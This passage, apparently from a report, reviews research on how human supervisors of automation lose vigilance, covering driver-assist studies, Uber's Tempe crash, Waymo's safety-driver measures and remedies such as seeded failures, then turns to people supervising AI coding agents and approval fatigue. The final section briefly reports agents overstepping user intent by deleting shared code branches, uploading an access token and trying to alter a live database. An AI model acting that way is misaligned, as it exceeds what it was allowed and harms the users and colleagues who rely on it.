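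People reported more sleepiness on the Level 3 ride than when driving, and showed more of the alpha brain rhythm associated with drowsiness. The researchers found no such difference between supervising and driving. Having to watch may keep people awake for a while, but the study was small and could have missed a modest difference, and 17 minutes is only a fraction of a safety driver's shift.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

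Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and MIT lent people cars fitted with cameras to find out how attention changes over weeks. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

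IIHS had announced the results a year earlier, then corrected them after finding errors in how its staff had coded the video. In the corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the volunteers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In a later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues found that the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist were about 9.6 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two. In the last two weeks, the odds with Pilot Assist were 17.4 times as high as when the volunteers drove manually (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 88).

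The interval is so wide because there was very little driving to analyse. In the last two weeks, the ten volunteers used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour in the analysed recordings, which covered driving on limited-access roads at over 25 mph. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or less than four minutes combined.

The 2024 analysis added two more groups, for 29 drivers in all. The table shows how much of the time they were handling a phone, the car's controls, food or some other object.

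| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they did not yet trust it. By the last two weeks they were more distracted with it, although only group B's increase with Pilot Assist was statistically significant. Group B's extra distraction came from activities such as eating and grooming. Its drivers handled their phones less than before and almost never took both hands off the wheel. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start, and used the system far more than the other groups.

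Automation may not have caused all of the increase. Groups A and C also became significantly more distracted when driving manually, probably because they got used to the car and perhaps to the cameras.

Volvo updated the software between groups, which might have shown whether drivers become less attentive as the system improves. After the first update, the car kept steering in places where it had previously stopped steering, such as curves and tunnels. Group B, the first to drive with this version, was hardly more distracted with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks than group A had been. Group C was much more distracted, but it also had a second update and drove more, and the researchers had stressed Pilot Assist's benefits in its training, whereas they had stressed the limitations to groups A and B. We can't tell which of these differences mattered.

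Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone who wants to eat may turn it on for that reason, or wait to eat until an easy stretch of road. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, addressed this by telling 30 commuters not to use automation on one randomly chosen day each week. Each drove one of five Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. They got more warnings from the car over time, but showed no significant increase in fatigue or fidgeting with automation compared with the control days. The rise in warnings fits the Volvo results, while the lack of extra fatigue suggests that drivers who are familiar with automation aren't necessarily tired.

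### Learning how long a reminder can wait

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied what happens when a car reminds its driver to pay attention. They lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had no experience with systems like Autopilot, and recorded 12,161 miles of driving with Autopilot on.

At the time, Autopilot still monitored attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, as it had in the Williston crash. If it detected none, it first showed an icon and a flashing blue light. Drivers could usually ignore these for up to about 15 seconds before the car beeped. If they still did nothing, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

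| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers learned to avoid the unpleasant later stages of the reminders, but they triggered the mild first stage more often. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, they spent more time looking down or over their shoulders and doing things unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the car warned them.

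The fall from 80% to 43% needs careful interpretation because it describes only moments when the car gave a reminder. In the first week, many drivers had a hand resting on the wheel but didn't turn it enough for the sensor to detect. Once they learned to nudge it, those reminders would become rarer, and drivers would have their hands off the wheel in a larger share of the remaining ones. This can't explain the whole change, though, because reminders that began with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles when the rows of the table are combined.

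The reminders also drew attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder but only 56% of the time during it, because many looked at the screen. They soon looked back, and a three-second distraction is probably harmless in most cases. Still, a driver can clear the reminder by looking at an icon and nudging the wheel, without checking the traffic.

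IIHS announced the results under the headline *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The researchers were more hopeful, reasoning that people who can learn a car's limits can also learn from stricter ones. The fall in lockouts gives this some support, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The study recorded behaviour only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, so it can't show how attentive the drivers were over a whole trip.

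### Were Autopilot owners vigilant after all?

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2019. They studied people driving their own Teslas and found that they used Autopilot for about a third of their miles but remained "functionally vigilant", meaning they still took control when Autopilot got into difficulty.

Differences between the drivers or the systems might explain the disagreement. Fridman's drivers had bought their cars and some had used Autopilot for a long time, while the IIHS volunteers were new to both the car and the automation. An experienced owner may know where Autopilot works poorly and watch closely there, but experience could also make an owner complacent, so its overall effect on attention is unclear. Differences between the systems can't fully explain the disagreement either, because Mueller and colleagues also studied Autopilot, though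 in later versions.

The difference in measures explains more. The IIHS studies counted glances, hands and phones, while Fridman's team looked at whether drivers dealt with difficulties. A driver may glance at a phone more often as the weeks pass and still look up in time for nearly every problem, particularly familiar ones. More distraction must raise the risk of missing something, but the Volvo and Tesla studies did not measure by how much.

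Fridman's measure also has the main weakness of an intervention log. It comes mainly from occasions when someone switched Autopilot off, so it would largely exclude difficulties that owners never noticed.

Autopilot also needed its owners' help fairly often. Koopman and Osyk would expect supervisors to stay alert when a car needs help that often, so even if Fridman's conclusion is right, it may not apply to a car that needs help once a month. Both sets of findings could plausibly be true of the same people, who looked away more as they grew used to the car but still coped with its frequent, familiar mistakes.

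### Hands-free systems

Some newer Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods if they keep watching the road. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using such a system began to respond to hazards later than when they drove manually, with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers responded before a hazard had fully developed. Those using automation may have been waiting for the car to act, like some of the people on Volvo's test track.

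BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In two crashes in early 2024, Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways at night and killed three people. NHTSA opened an investigation and stepped it up in January 2025. Stationary objects were also the hazard in Victor's experiments. But prosecutors charged one of the two drivers with driving while drunk, so that crash is poor evidence about how automation affects a sober person's attention.

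### Paid safety drivers

Research on car owners can't establish whether paid safety drivers are more attentive, because the two groups watch under different conditions. A safety driver is at work, has more training than an owner, and may have an employer who reviews the video, whereas the people in Google's employee trial and the IIHS studies mainly wanted to get somewhere. But an owner can switch the system off when tired of watching it, while a safety driver has to watch for a whole shift, often on the same few streets.

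Waymo's record from the Phoenix area covers collisions rather than lapses of attention, so it gives only some idea of how its operators performed. Waymo's simulations of its 2019 takeovers suggest that operators prevented a contact with another road user only about once every 200,000 miles. At an average of 20 mph, that is once in 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Most operators could therefore have worked for years without preventing a collision, though they also took over for many lesser reasons.

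*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* groups collisions by type, which allows a rough estimate of how often these operators missed something. The estimate counts only sideswipes and angled collisions, such as those at junctions, because operators could rarely have prevented rear-end collisions. Simulation suggests that operators prevented 23 sideswipes and angled collisions, while two happened. The data also include 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

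If a fully attentive operator could have prevented all 25 events, Waymo's operators missed 8% of them. With so few, the true figure could be from about 1% to 26%. Even the upper end is slightly below the 28% of people who crashed on Volvo's test track, though the situations were too different for a close comparison. This is some evidence that paid supervisors can remain useful when they are rarely needed.

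But the estimate has a serious bias. Nearly all of the contacts, actual and simulated, involved a mistake by another road user, such as a driver turning across the Waymo's path. Operators can see such mistakes coming and have a lifetime of experience with them. With a software failure like the one in Tempe, everything may look normal until the car fails to brake. So Waymo's operators may have been good at catching other road users' mistakes but missed a larger share of the car's own.

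In June 2018, one of Waymo's minivans hit the median of a freeway in Mountain View, California. The Information later reported that the safety driver had dozed off after about an hour and accidentally pressed the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving software. By that account, the car had been driving itself adequately until then, and the supervisor caused the crash. A miss rate would not include it, because the software had not failed.

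## Measures to keep supervisors attentive, and how well they work

Uber put its self-driving test cars back on public roads on December 20, 2018, nine months after the Tempe crash. They drove only a one-mile loop near the self-driving division's headquarters in Pittsburgh. The NTSB recorded what had changed since the crash.

| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
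| Who logs events | The driver | The person in the passenger seat |
| Check on attention | Video that managers rarely watched | A camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Longest drive before a compulsory break | 4.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Most time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |
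| Volvo's automatic braking | Off in self-driving mode | On |
| Uber's own emergency braking | Waits one second, then brakes hard only if that would prevent a crash | Brakes at once, even if it can only soften a crash |

Uber now called its safety drivers "mission specialists" and gave new ones at least 30 hours of instruction, including how the two people in the car should communicate. The specialist in the passenger seat was also supposed to watch the road. Drivers signed the phone policy as a separate document. Any employee could ask the company to suspend testing over a safety concern.

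Some of these measures, such as limiting the car's speed, help even when nobody is paying attention. At the braking rate police measured in Tempe, a car needs about 74 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 23 feet from 25 mph. But a slow car on a one-mile loop encounters few of the situations it will eventually have to handle.

Uber made the changes at the same time and then drove very little, so we can't tell from its experience which of them kept drivers attentive. The NTSB concluded only that the second person and the new camera began to address the earlier lack of oversight.

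### What became of the recommendations

In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and to judge whether the company's safeguards included adequate monitoring of the driver's engagement. It asked Arizona to require an application that included a plan for inattentive drivers, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

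The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. NHTSA ordered companies in June 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but in 2025 the self-assessments were still voluntary. A company can file a crash report without explaining how it keeps its safety drivers attentive. California's 2026 rules are closer to what the NTSB wanted, because they require a permit and a safety case and cover test-driver training.

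The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks across an organisation. Uber expected this to take until 2024. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another company developing the technology, so it never completed the work itself.

### Guidance for test drivers

In November 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an SAE-affiliated industry group, published voluntary guidance on safety drivers in Level 4 and Level 5 test cars. AVSC (2019) recommends a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline, at least two people in the car during early testing, and some form of driver monitoring. If the monitor doesn't sound warnings in real time, the company should periodically review the recordings. Neither person may use a personal device while the car is driving itself, and they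 should talk only about its safe operation.

AVSC acknowledges that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. It tells companies to consider the system's maturity when setting breaks and working hours, and notes that monitoring may become more important as the technology matures. But it specifically recommends a second person only for early testing. If Koopman and Osyk are right that supervision should tighten as a car goes from immature to moderately mature, a company that follows this advice could remove the second person just when the driver needs more help.

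SAE International has had guidance on road tests since 2015. The current edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), covers Level 3 to Level 5 prototypes with a safety driver on board. SAE revised it to incorporate AVSC's guidance and upgraded it from an information report to a recommended practice. It excludes remote test drivers because SAE thought too little was known about them to offer even preliminary advice. It also doesn't cover collecting data on drivers' performance, so a company could follow it fully and still not know its drivers' miss rate.

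### Waymo's fatigue programme

Waymo had a fatigue programme for its test drivers by 2020, when Webb, Smith and colleagues described the company's safety methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. In 2022 the company published a fuller proposal, *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, for preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue during road tests.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) summarizes Waymo's measures. Drivers regularly report how tired they feel in an online survey, which is not supposed to be used to judge their performance. A monitoring system can alert a tired driver with a tone, a vibration under the seat and a flashing light, and can send live video to remote assessors. On monotonous drives, drivers also get small mental tasks, apparently including questions about the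 weather or the road that they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Waymo plans shifts to limit fatigue and gives tired drivers other work.

The programme also includes a second alert after the car returns to manual control, in case the driver switched off the automation by accident. This might have helped in the 2018 Mountain View crash, where a dozing driver reportedly did so by pressing the accelerator.

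*Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (Axios, 2022) reports that Francesca Favaro, who led Waymo's work on safety best practices, said cameras could help but were not enough alone. Neither article gives figures on how much the programme helps. The programme also mainly targets fatigue, and a well-rested driver can still trust a good car too much.

### Shorter watches and breaks

Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that rest reduces the vigilance decrement, whether the breaks last half an hour, as in Mackworth's work, or under two minutes, as in Helton and Russell's. But much of the decline in such experiments comes within the first half hour, and both Uber and AVSC allow two hours between breaks.

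AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers. It refers companies to American limits for other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and 11 hours of driving for truckers. These limits are a poor guide to how long someone can watch a machine that rarely needs intervention.

Two trained people could swap seats every half hour. But the driver would be changing tasks rather than resting, and Helton and Russell found that switching to another demanding task helped less than resting.

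Breaks probably do little to reduce complacency, because a driver returns from a break with the same trust in the car. Breaks would not have solved the problem in Tempe either, where the show was already streaming when the car reached public roads.

### A second person

A colleague in the car makes it harder for the driver to use a phone unnoticed, which is probably the most reliable benefit of having a second person there. Two of the drivers Uber fired for taking photographs said they wouldn't have done so with someone beside them.

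Catching a failure in time is harder. The passenger in an ordinary car has no brake pedal, so they have to notice the hazard, realise that the car isn't responding and warn the driver, who then has to react. Even an attentive driver in Tempe would have had only two to four seconds. The passenger in Uber's revised arrangement also had to log events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

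Each person may also rely on the other. Suppose a driver working alone misses 20% of failures, and a passenger would catch half of those in time, so together they miss 10%. If the driver relaxes because someone else is watching and starts to miss 40%, the pair misses 20%, the same share the driver missed alone.

Experiments suggest this is a real risk. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews on a simulated flight were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had failed to report. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Helene Cymek found that people checked an automated system less when they shared the job with someone else. These experiments didn't test whether a colleague's presence stops a driver from streaming television, so they don't show that Uber was wrong to bring the second person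 back.

AVSC recommends dividing the work clearly between the two people, partly to minimise duplicated effort, though either should feel free to raise a concern. This makes sense for logging and navigation, but two people watching the road are useful as a safeguard only if they duplicate each other's work.

### Cameras that track the driver's gaze

On the night of the crash, Uber's new camera would have flagged plenty of inattention, including the driver's 26.5-second glance away from the road on the first lap. A supervisor who responded promptly could have ended the trip before the car reached Herzberg.

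The chime alone might not have prevented the crash. The driver looked down about six seconds before impact and, by the NTSB's cautious estimate, needed to be braking hard by about two seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds of looking away would have left her about one second to look up, understand the situation and brake. A chime after four seconds would have left her no time. A gaze camera is therefore more useful for discouraging long glances than for interrupting one in time to prevent a crash.

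That works only if drivers expect someone to act on the reports. Uber told the NTSB that it used the camera as a coaching tool. An outside review that Uber commissioned had also recommended periodic, unannounced checks on drivers. These are harder to prepare for than a chime that sounds after a fixed number of seconds. Car owners soon learned how long they could ignore Autopilot's reminders, and safety drivers might similarly learn the limits of their own system.

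A camera can't detect whether someone facing the road is thinking about it. A gaze alert would not have helped the people on Volvo's test track who hit an obstacle they were looking at, because they needed to understand that the car might not brake.

AVSC also advises companies to use mature monitoring technology and not to test a new monitor on public roads at the same time as a new car.

### Returning the task to manual control

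Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) tested a different approach in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. They used the flight-simulator tasks from the 1993 complacency experiments, in which people flew manually while a computer monitored the engine gauges. During the second of three 30-minute sessions, some people monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again.

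Everyone was poor at catching the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, those who had taken over the gauges caught significantly more failures than those whose gauges had stayed automated. The benefit was similar whether the researchers gave the task back to everyone in a group or only to people who had been monitoring badly. The evidence for this remedy is better than for most others because the researchers measured missed failures instead of sleepiness or glances.

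A safety driver could similarly drive part of each route by hand, which would also help preserve the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. But people who monitored the gauges by hand practised finding the same kind of malfunction that they later had to catch when the computer missed it, whereas ten minutes of ordinary driving gives a safety driver no practice at noticing that the software has overlooked a pedestrian.

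Manual driving also has drawbacks. Those miles provide less evidence about the software because it isn't driving, and each change of control could cause confusion about who is driving. The experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so a company would also have to find out how often to repeat that period.

### Training that includes failures

Telling people that a system can fail has a limited effect. After classroom training, 16 of 60 people still crashed on Volvo's test track. Letting people experience failures may work better.

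In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process-control system with a computer that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers exposed some of them to rare wrong diagnoses during training, then measured how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting the computer's advice.

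People who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked more of the information, but still not everything they needed to verify the advice. Some participants followed the computer when it was wrong. The study was small, but it measured checking directly instead of inferring complacency from a single missed failure.

Experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare people for others. On Volvo's track, five of 16 people who had experienced a lane drift still hit a garbage bag later in the drive. Training should therefore include many kinds of failure, especially rare and dangerous ones.

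AVSC recommends this kind of practice on closed courses, and suggests simulators for failures too dangerous to stage. It also recommends refresher training in skills drivers rarely use on the road, and a briefing at least once a day on software updates and known limitations. Drivers can learn from the briefing where to expect trouble, but it can't cover failures that nobody at the company has discovered.

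### Seeded failures

A *seeded failure* is a harmless artificial failure that an employer inserts into ordinary work to keep supervisors alert or to measure their miss rate. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which a checkpoint's X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener should flag it, and the machine then shows that it was artificial. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see far more weapons than passengers bring.

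Some evidence suggests that more frequent targets help. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. But after short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, people kept a better criterion for deciding whether a target was present, even when targets became rare again. This supports mixing bursts of practice into supervisors' work, though the experiments involved visual search, not driving.

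Test events are harder to plant in driving than in X-ray images. A company can't safely make a test car swerve towards a cyclist to see whether its driver is paying attention, and AVSC rules out fault-injection evaluations on public roads. A company could stage failures on a closed course or in a simulator, but drivers there would know they were being tested.

Waymo's button tasks are safe on a public road, but they don't measure whether a driver would notice the car making a mistake. A driver who answers a question about the weather is awake, but might still not notice that the car has failed to slow down.

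### Estimating a miss rate from 20 seeded failures

Suppose a company seeds 20 failures in a month and its drivers catch 12. They missed eight, so the estimated miss rate is:

m = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

If drivers miss 8 of 20 seeded failures, their estimated miss rate is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 370 seeded failures. If the drivers caught 16 of 20 the next month, up from 12, the improvement could easily be chance.

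Even a rough estimate of the miss rate makes the intervention log more useful, because the log alone gives no estimate of how many failures went uncorrected. Suppose the drivers also corrected 30 real failures that month. If they missed real failures at the same 40% rate, those 30 were 60% of the total, so the car failed about 50 times and about 20 failures went uncorrected. Across the confidence interval for the miss rate, the number of uncorrected failures could be from about 7 to 53.

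The interval is calculated as if the 20 results were independent. If they all came from two or three drivers, the company would know much less about its other drivers than the interval suggests.

The true miss rate is probably higher than the estimate, because seeded failures are likely to be easier to spot than real ones. Engineers can seed only failures they have thought of and can stage safely, so these tend to be obvious errors on quiet roads, where drivers have attention to spare. Drivers may also learn to recognise seeded failures by small oddities or by their timing.

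Seeding also makes failures more common, which tends to make people better at catching them. This is useful while the seeding continues, but a miss rate measured during seeding may underestimate the rate without it. The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of failure the company seeds, since the students in Chan and Chan's study missed a larger share of whichever target was rare.

Fake failures could also occasionally make drivers seem less attentive than they are, because a driver who recognises a fake may not bother to respond, and the company would count that as a miss. More dangerously, a driver who is used to fakes may mistake a real failure for a test and hesitate.

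### How seeding changes the incentive to watch

Seeded failures can also make watching more worthwhile. In the earlier example of random glances, the supervisor lost one unit per glance and 100 units per missed fault, and the best choice was to stop looking once faults came only every 100 minutes.

Suppose the employer adds a seeded fault every 20 minutes, and missing one also costs the supervisor 100 units, perhaps through a lost bonus. If real faults are very rare, the supervisor's best miss rate is now about:

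1 ÷ (100 × 1/20) = 20%

The supervisor's miss rate stays near 20% however rarely the machine fails. If a real fault occurs every 1,000 minutes, one gets past the supervisor about every 5,000 minutes instead of every 1,000.

Seeding faults only works if the supervisor can't tell them from real ones and the employer records misses and acts on them. Uber's bonus criteria gave its drivers little financial reason to watch more closely.

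### Conversation and added activity

AVSC wants people in a test car to talk only about its safe operation, whereas Waymo gives its drivers extra mental tasks. These approaches are compatible if the tasks keep the driver's attention on the road. The gauge experiments show the danger of tasks that draw attention away from it.

Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, tested a talking assistant with 40 people in a Level 3 prototype on a closed test track. After half an hour of videos and planned takeovers, they sat through seven nearly identical three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, the assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking, for example, what they could see around them or whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation.

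Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before the drive and at the start of the fifth and seventh laps. Those who talked to the assistant felt significantly less sleepy after the conversation than before it. By the seventh lap they also felt less sleepy than the other group (p = 0.028), although the two groups had not differed significantly before the conversation.

The last rating came about a minute after the conversation, so the study can't show how long the benefit lasted. The participants also knew the research was about a digital assistant, which may have influenced their ratings. There was no third group that heard, say, a simple tone, so we can't tell whether the conversation itself helped or whether any interruption would have had the same effect.

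A bigger limitation is that the study measured sleepiness, not how often people missed problems. Every participant had a planned takeover on the last lap, but the study did not analyse how well they handled it. Their job was also easier than a safety driver's, because a Level 3 car is supposed to tell its user when to take over.

Some participants found the assistant made it harder to focus on the road. This was more common among people who had not become sleepier during the drive, which suggests that an assistant should speak only when a driver needs it. Another participant touched the steering wheel when the voice first spoke, then relaxed when they realised it was not a takeover request.

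Cockram and colleagues also describe earlier simulator research by Mahajan and colleagues, in which recorded voice messages played every three minutes. Drivers who heard them were less sleepy, and in a follow-up they were 39% more likely to take over successfully. The takeover result is closer to what matters in a trial, but taking over when asked is still easier than noticing a failure the car hasn't announced.

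### Moving urgent protection to an automatic system

Some failures leave even a reasonably attentive driver only a second or two to respond. The alternative is to give the most urgent part of the job to a separate automatic system. Uber did this by leaving Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched on. It changed the frequency of its own radars so they no longer interfered with Volvo's, and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority in different circumstances.

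An automatic brake responds as quickly after a thousand uneventful miles as it did at the start. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, automatic braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations without any help from the driver. If a backup prevented 85% of the collisions that the driver failed to prevent, the driver's miss rate could rise more than sixfold before the street became as dangerous as it was without the backup. However, the 85% comes from variations on a single crash, and a backup would probably do worse across all the failures a test car might have.

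Speed is one limit on automatic braking. The NTSB cites European tests in which a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology as Uber's car, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided hitting an adult crossing its path. Uber's car was travelling at about 45 mph in the seconds before the crash. The 25 mph limit that Uber later adopted therefore helps the automatic brake as well as the driver.

False alarms are another limit, and they were the reason Uber had restrained its system's braking. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the one-second delay, but it was testing only at speeds up to 25 mph at the time. At higher speeds, unnecessary braking is more dangerous, and the system has to identify hazards from farther away.

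The backup also has to be independent of the system it backs up. If both use the same camera or the same software to recognise pedestrians, they may miss the same person. Volvo's system had its own radar and software, but it used the same brakes as Uber's. Separate sensors can also fail together in heavy rain or glare.

A system like this is designed mainly to prevent collisions with things ahead. It won't necessarily stop a car from running a red light, turning into the path of a truck or following the wrong lane through roadworks. People are still useful when a problem develops slowly enough for them to understand and correct it.

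People may also trust the backup too much. Drivers might watch less closely because they expect the car to brake, and managers might treat the backup as a reason to remove the second person.

To check for this, the company would have to record every time the backup braked and whether the driver had already begun to respond. If the driver had not, the main software and the driver had probably both missed a hazard that the backup caught, and the company could count a failure that would be missing from its intervention log.

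## People supervising AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Makers of AI coding agents have faced a similar choice between a human check and an automatic one. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can carry out a long task by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers, who were the first to use them on a large scale.

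### How approval fatigue arises

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally stopped by default before every file change or shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and showed the user what it was about to do. The user could approve the action, reject it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind.

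AI agents have good reason to ask for approval before acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases inside the company where agents went further than the user intended, by deleting branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and trying to alter a live database.

But nearly all requests are harmless, and after many of them people tend to approve without reading, a habit known as *approval fatigue*. Gomes and McPeak likewise write on the website of Cursor, which makes another coding agent, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

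Too many requests can reduce a user's vigilance. Each one interrupts the user and takes effort to read, so attention can decline over a busy afternoon even if many of the requests are dangerous. Vigilance can also fall when dangerous requests are rare. Someone who gets only three requests a day may stop expecting a dangerous one if none has appeared for months, which would be consistent with the low-prevalence effect.

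Overload and the rarity of dangerous requests need different remedies. Breaks help with overload but do little about rarity. Seeded failures make dangerous requests less rare but give supervisors more to read. Making the agent safer makes dangerous requests even rarer without reducing the total number of requests. Filtering out harmless requests should help with both problems.

A user can also reasonably choose not to read every request. Suppose one request in 5,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly. The user would have to read for about 28 hours, on average, to find one dangerous request. If the harm would fall mainly on customers or colleagues, the user has little reason to spend that time.

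### How agents differ from cars

An agent that has asked for permission waits for an answer, for hours if necessary, whereas a car keeps moving while its safety driver decides what to do. The agent's supervisor therefore has far more time than the two to four seconds available in Tempe. The request also signals when to look, which a safety driver can't count on. In that respect the job is closer to a Level 3 user's, except that a Level 3 car is supposed to request help only occasionally. Its driver would soon learn to ignore a takeover alert that sounded at every junction.

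People can also review an agent's work later. Developers record each change to their code and can usually restore an earlier version, whereas nobody can undo a collision. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so someone has to check what the agent did as well as what it produced. Only 20% of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

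An agent's speed makes it harder to supervise. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. The problem grows when agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that human oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene.

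One person may also supervise several agents at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually opens three or four sessions and checks on them when he needs to, so the sessions compete for his attention. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams, which is a sensible way to divide his attention if he can tell in advance where a mistake would matter.

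### What users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's engineers had earlier put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9% of requests. Approval rates, like intervention logs, also don't record the problems that reviewers miss.

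Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they read requests that seem worth reading. But a plan contains more decisions to disagree with, so users would probably reject plans more often than commands even if they read both equally carefully.

Many users have turned off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

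The developers in Wu's survey described similar habits. Of the 203, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier users may hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

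These are people's own accounts of their habits, from a sample recruited through social media and a paid survey site. We can't use them to measure how many dangerous actions anyone approved. Still, approval fatigue seems to be more than general carelessness, since many of the same people review code closely.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By 750 sessions the figure exceeds 40%. This could look like vigilance decay, except that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. The share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting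 and stopping.)

Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, in which people stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, concluding that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The increase in interruptions could also occur without any change in attention. Suppose a new user corrects the agent in 9% of turns, by rejecting a request in 4% and interrupting in 5%. If that user switches to automatic approval and corrects the agent just as often, every correction has to be an interruption, so interruptions rise to 9% of turns. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

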